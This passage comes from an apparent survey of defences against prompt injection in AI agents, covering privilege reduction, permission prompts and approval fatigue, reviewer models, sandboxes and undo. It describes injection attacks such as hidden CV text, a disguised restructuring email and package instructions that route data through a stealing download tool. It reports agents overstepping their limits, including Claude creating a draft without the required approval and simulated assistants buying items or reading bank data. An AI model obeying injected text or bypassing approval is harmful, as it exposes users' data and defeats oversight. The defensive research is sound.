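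On a larger set of 200 attacks, IntentFlow's results depended on the kind of argument attacked. None of the 134 attacks on recipients, file paths and other arguments that direct the call succeeded. Of the 32 attacks on content, 24 succeeded, including every attack on email subjects, event descriptions and file contents. These poisoned arguments got through because content fields are supposed to accept material from documents. Conditions were also favourable, since Ameur and colleagues supplied the correct record of the user's intent and told the system which documents contained attacks. In a separate test on requests involving network addresses, the strict version completed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests.

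### Lowering the model's privileges

David C recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends an email has no right to use the recipient's tools, so a model reading the email should not have access to them either.

This rule gives strong protection and doesn't require judging whether the email is malicious, but it also rules out much of what people want from an agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that an ordinary tool-calling agent could not usefully call an email function that accepts only trusted text, because the check would always fail. The designer has to restructure the agent before it can send anything. In one example, a quarantined model extracts the sender's address from an email, and the subject and body come from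 elsewhere. Noninterference then protects the subject and body, but the address still depends on the email's contents.

Some tasks need the privileges of both parties. Running Hardy's compiler with only the customer's privileges would have protected the billing file but stopped the compiler from recording its statistics. Similarly, a job candidate is not allowed to score CVs, so a model with only the candidate's privileges could not do the recruiter's task. An employer could instead limit the model to scoring one CV at a time and have a person choose whom to interview. Text hidden in a CV could then raise only that candidate's score, though the score would still be wrong.

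### Deceived clerks

One objection to this criticism is that people with legitimate permissions get deceived too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Customers sometimes lie, and the employer expects some lies to work, so software limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent as on a human in its position. Capability security was never meant to ensure that the worker decides correctly, or that a Solitaire program allowed to save one file plays fairly.

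The objection is right that capability security was meant to keep the damage from a hostile program within the permissions granted. Critics who fault it for the inflated CV score expect something else from it. They have a better case against anyone who presents least privilege as a complete answer to prompt injection.

The comparison with clerks is less reassuring about how much damage to expect. In their *IEEE Spectrum* essay, Schneier and Raghavan say that current models are far more gullible than people. A fast-food worker knows what customers normally ask for, can stop when something seems wrong and can fetch a manager. These defences also fail, as when a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. But employers rely on them for everything that the formal limits do not cover. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, disguised as a routine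 email about company restructuring, that worked half the time in testing. If a model's judgement is weaker than a clerk's, its permissions have to be tighter to keep losses the same, and it will then complete fewer tasks.

Refund limits also work because software can add up money. No comparable rule limits how misleading a summary can be, and a recruiter who reads a misleading summary can find the error only by checking the CV.

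## Permission prompts and the attention of users

Several of the systems described so far require a decision from the user when their rules don't cover a case. ceLLMate has the user confirm the permissions a model has selected, Progent needs approval to widen a policy, and the signed-task system of Sharma and colleagues prompts the user about the $301 payment. These are all permission prompts, which are requests that the user approve or refuse an action before it happens. Prompts protect people only if people read them, and the designers of capability systems tried to do without prompts.

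### Grants that need no prompt

Ka-Ping Yee called the capability approach security by designation. Yee contrasted it with security by admonition, in which software interrupts the user with a warning and waits for a decision. When a user chooses a file in a file picker, that choice also grants access to the file, so a separate permission prompt would be pointless. In 2012 Franziska Roesner and colleagues applied the idea to devices such as cameras and location sensors and called it user-driven access control. An app that takes photos includes a camera button that the operating system draws and controls. When the user presses it to take a photo, the system gives the app access to the camera for that purpose.

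Both designs need the user to do something that identifies the resource, but a user who delegates a task to an agent no longer does this. By the time the agent consults the user, it has already chosen the file or payee, and the user can only say yes or no.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that users once opened their files directly, whereas an agent may now run hundreds of file operations and shell commands to finish one task. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that prompts were tolerable on phones because an app requests only a few resources and its user is already tapping through screens. An agent may need many pieces of data for a single request, and the user is usually doing something else while it works.

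A programmer who starts a coding agent in a project folder still designates that folder, and software can confine the agent to it. But a folder is a coarse choice, and agents often have good reasons to go outside it, for instance to read a configuration file. Of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, 42% involved files outside the project.

### How carefully people read prompts

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) called human approval the best defence then available against prompt injection, but he expected it to fail. He argued that assistants are meant to remove tedium, and that users who had to approve everything would suffer "dialog fatigue" and learn to click OK as fast as possible. Most researchers now use the term "approval fatigue" for this decline in attention as permission prompts are repeated.

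Developers' figures fit the prediction. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August. A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, since most of the commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

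The August article reports a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

That drop is fairly direct evidence of fatigue, although the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic sells the automated reviewer it compared them with. Still, about five in six approved the dangerous command even early on, and fatigue can't explain most of those early approvals.

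This may be partly because prompts often don't show what an action will do. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 31 of them, the user had approved a command without being able to tell its effect from the prompt. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Another 80 reports involved automatic approval, where users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These reports illustrate how approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because public reports over-represent spectacular losses.

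A browser game points to the same weakness. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, collected 409,000 decisions from players who approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. The overall miss rate is a poor guide to ordinary work, because about 34% of the commands were threats and the players knew it was a test, but comparisons between commands are more useful. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, even though the history just above the prompt showed that the project script it runs sent data to an outside server. They also blocked the routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time.

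In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Respondents probably overstated how careful they were, but their answers suggest that users save their attention for certain requests rather than becoming careless about all of them.

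### Rules that users write themselves

Users would see fewer prompts if they could write good standing rules. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that somebody has to specify and maintain the system's policies. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, praised the system but was "deeply nervous" about anything that makes end users think about security policies. After two decades in application security, Willison still had trouble with the permission rules of Amazon's cloud service.

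In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested user-written permission rules on 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, in which it handled email, a trip to the airport and the tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were required by the user's requests and 7 were overreach, meaning they fell outside the user's task. The overreach included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

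One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It passed 8 and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside those categories and ran automatically.

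| | Approve every action (34 people) | Model review (44 people) | User-written rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant complete nearly all the required work. The rules saved some time, but not a statistically significant amount.

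The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the user. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The "ask" rules referred 199 attempts at overreach to users, who approved 133 of them. The other 15 overreach actions that went ahead, of 148 in total, ran under "allow" rules. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones. They could not have known this outcome in advance, and "ask" was a reasonable choice for anyone who might later want help with a budget.

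Per-action approval did better here than the design with fewer prompts. This complicates the argument that each extra prompt wears down attention, since the group with 18 prompts was the most careful. But 18 prompts in a session of about eleven minutes can't measure fatigue over weeks of use, and in Anthropic's experiment the refusal rate was lowest after fifty prompts. Still, Yan's result shows that cutting prompts need not make people more careful with those that remain.

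The rule-writers may have approved so much because they felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but Yan did not collect their reasons. The groups also saw different selections of prompts, since a "never" rule removed some actions that the person who wrote it would have refused. Recruitment was not fully random either, because Yan later added participants to the rules group alone. The gap was similar, at 25.0 points, among those recruited before that.

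Approving an action that goes beyond the original request is also not always a mistake. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many travellers would welcome that call. Yan judged actions by whether the original requests covered them, but a person who says yes to a clear question has arguably extended the request. The lounge pass is harder to judge because nobody was spending real money.

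When programmers write rules to stop permission prompts, they usually grant far more than the task needs. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which amounts to allowing everything. OpenAI found that some of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`.

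Software could instead learn rules from a user's past approvals. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicts whether a person would share a piece of data with a tool, using earlier answers from that person and from similar people. In a study of 205 participants, it was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the predictions it was most confident about. However, the participants were answering survey scenarios. Salerno and colleagues warn that people at work may repeatedly approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline, and that software trained on those approvals will learn to approve requests nobody has read.

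### Sandboxes, reviewing models and undo

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposals for letting users control agents' permissions and tries out five commercial agents. None of the proposals fully met all three of the survey's criteria: little effort for the user, precisely defined policies, and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

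The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between constant prompts and review by a model that users could barely inspect or control. In one test, Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without prompting them. Its explanation was that it had inferred permission from their request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

A sandbox avoids many prompts by confining the agent to certain files and network connections and letting it act freely within those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user.

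Sandboxes enforce their limits whatever the model outputs, but the limits are often too strict or too loose. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, or failed to protect files inside it. Some users were asked so often to allow actions outside the sandbox that they switched it off. This is the same gap between granted and needed permissions, and here it also wears out the user's patience.

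OpenAI uses a second model to review the remaining 720 actions. It approved 713 and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals, the agent found a safer route, so only 3 actions reached a person. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay in place and the model reviews only requests that a person would otherwise have reviewed.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that a reviewer model answers permission prompts better than users do. In an experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models with the reviewer on. The reviewer can explain little of that second result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it.

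A model that reviews an agent's actions is another untrusted interpreter. Capability security takes the decision about what is permitted away from the program requesting the action. Here, one language model proposes an action based on the user's request, and a second interprets the same request to decide whether the user permitted it. Anthropic protects the second model by giving it only the user's messages and the proposed tool calls. This excludes the web pages and files that might contain an attacker's instructions, as well as the agent's arguments for the action. An attacker therefore cannot address the reviewer directly, but can still influence the command it reviews.

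The reviewer most often failed at determining what a plain-language request covers. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a code project) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

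Willison's view of these reviewers has shifted. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published in March, Willison (2026) was unconvinced by any protection that relied on AI and wanted a deterministic sandbox. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August, Willison (2026) accepted that model review is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that 11% of dangerous commands still get through. Willison also described an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, using a download tool that steals data. No reviewer seems likely to catch this, because the command looks ordinary and fits the task.

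The case for a reviewing model is therefore strongest when it replaces a person who has stopped reading permission prompts, and a sandbox limits the damage from its mistakes. Anthropic itself advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. Widening the sandbox because a reviewing model is present would make the model's guesses about consent the main protection.

A system can also ask for the user's approval after the agent acts instead of before. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed, so the agent can undo its own mistakes. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks,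 agents succeeded as often as with ordinary permission prompts and interrupted the user less.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files. The prompt shows the file and the operation, such as reading the user's private login key, regardless of which command the agent used. This restores some of what a file picker provided, because the user at least decides about a specific file. The method works because a file system can hold back a deletion, but it can't hold back a payment or an email that the agent has already sent.
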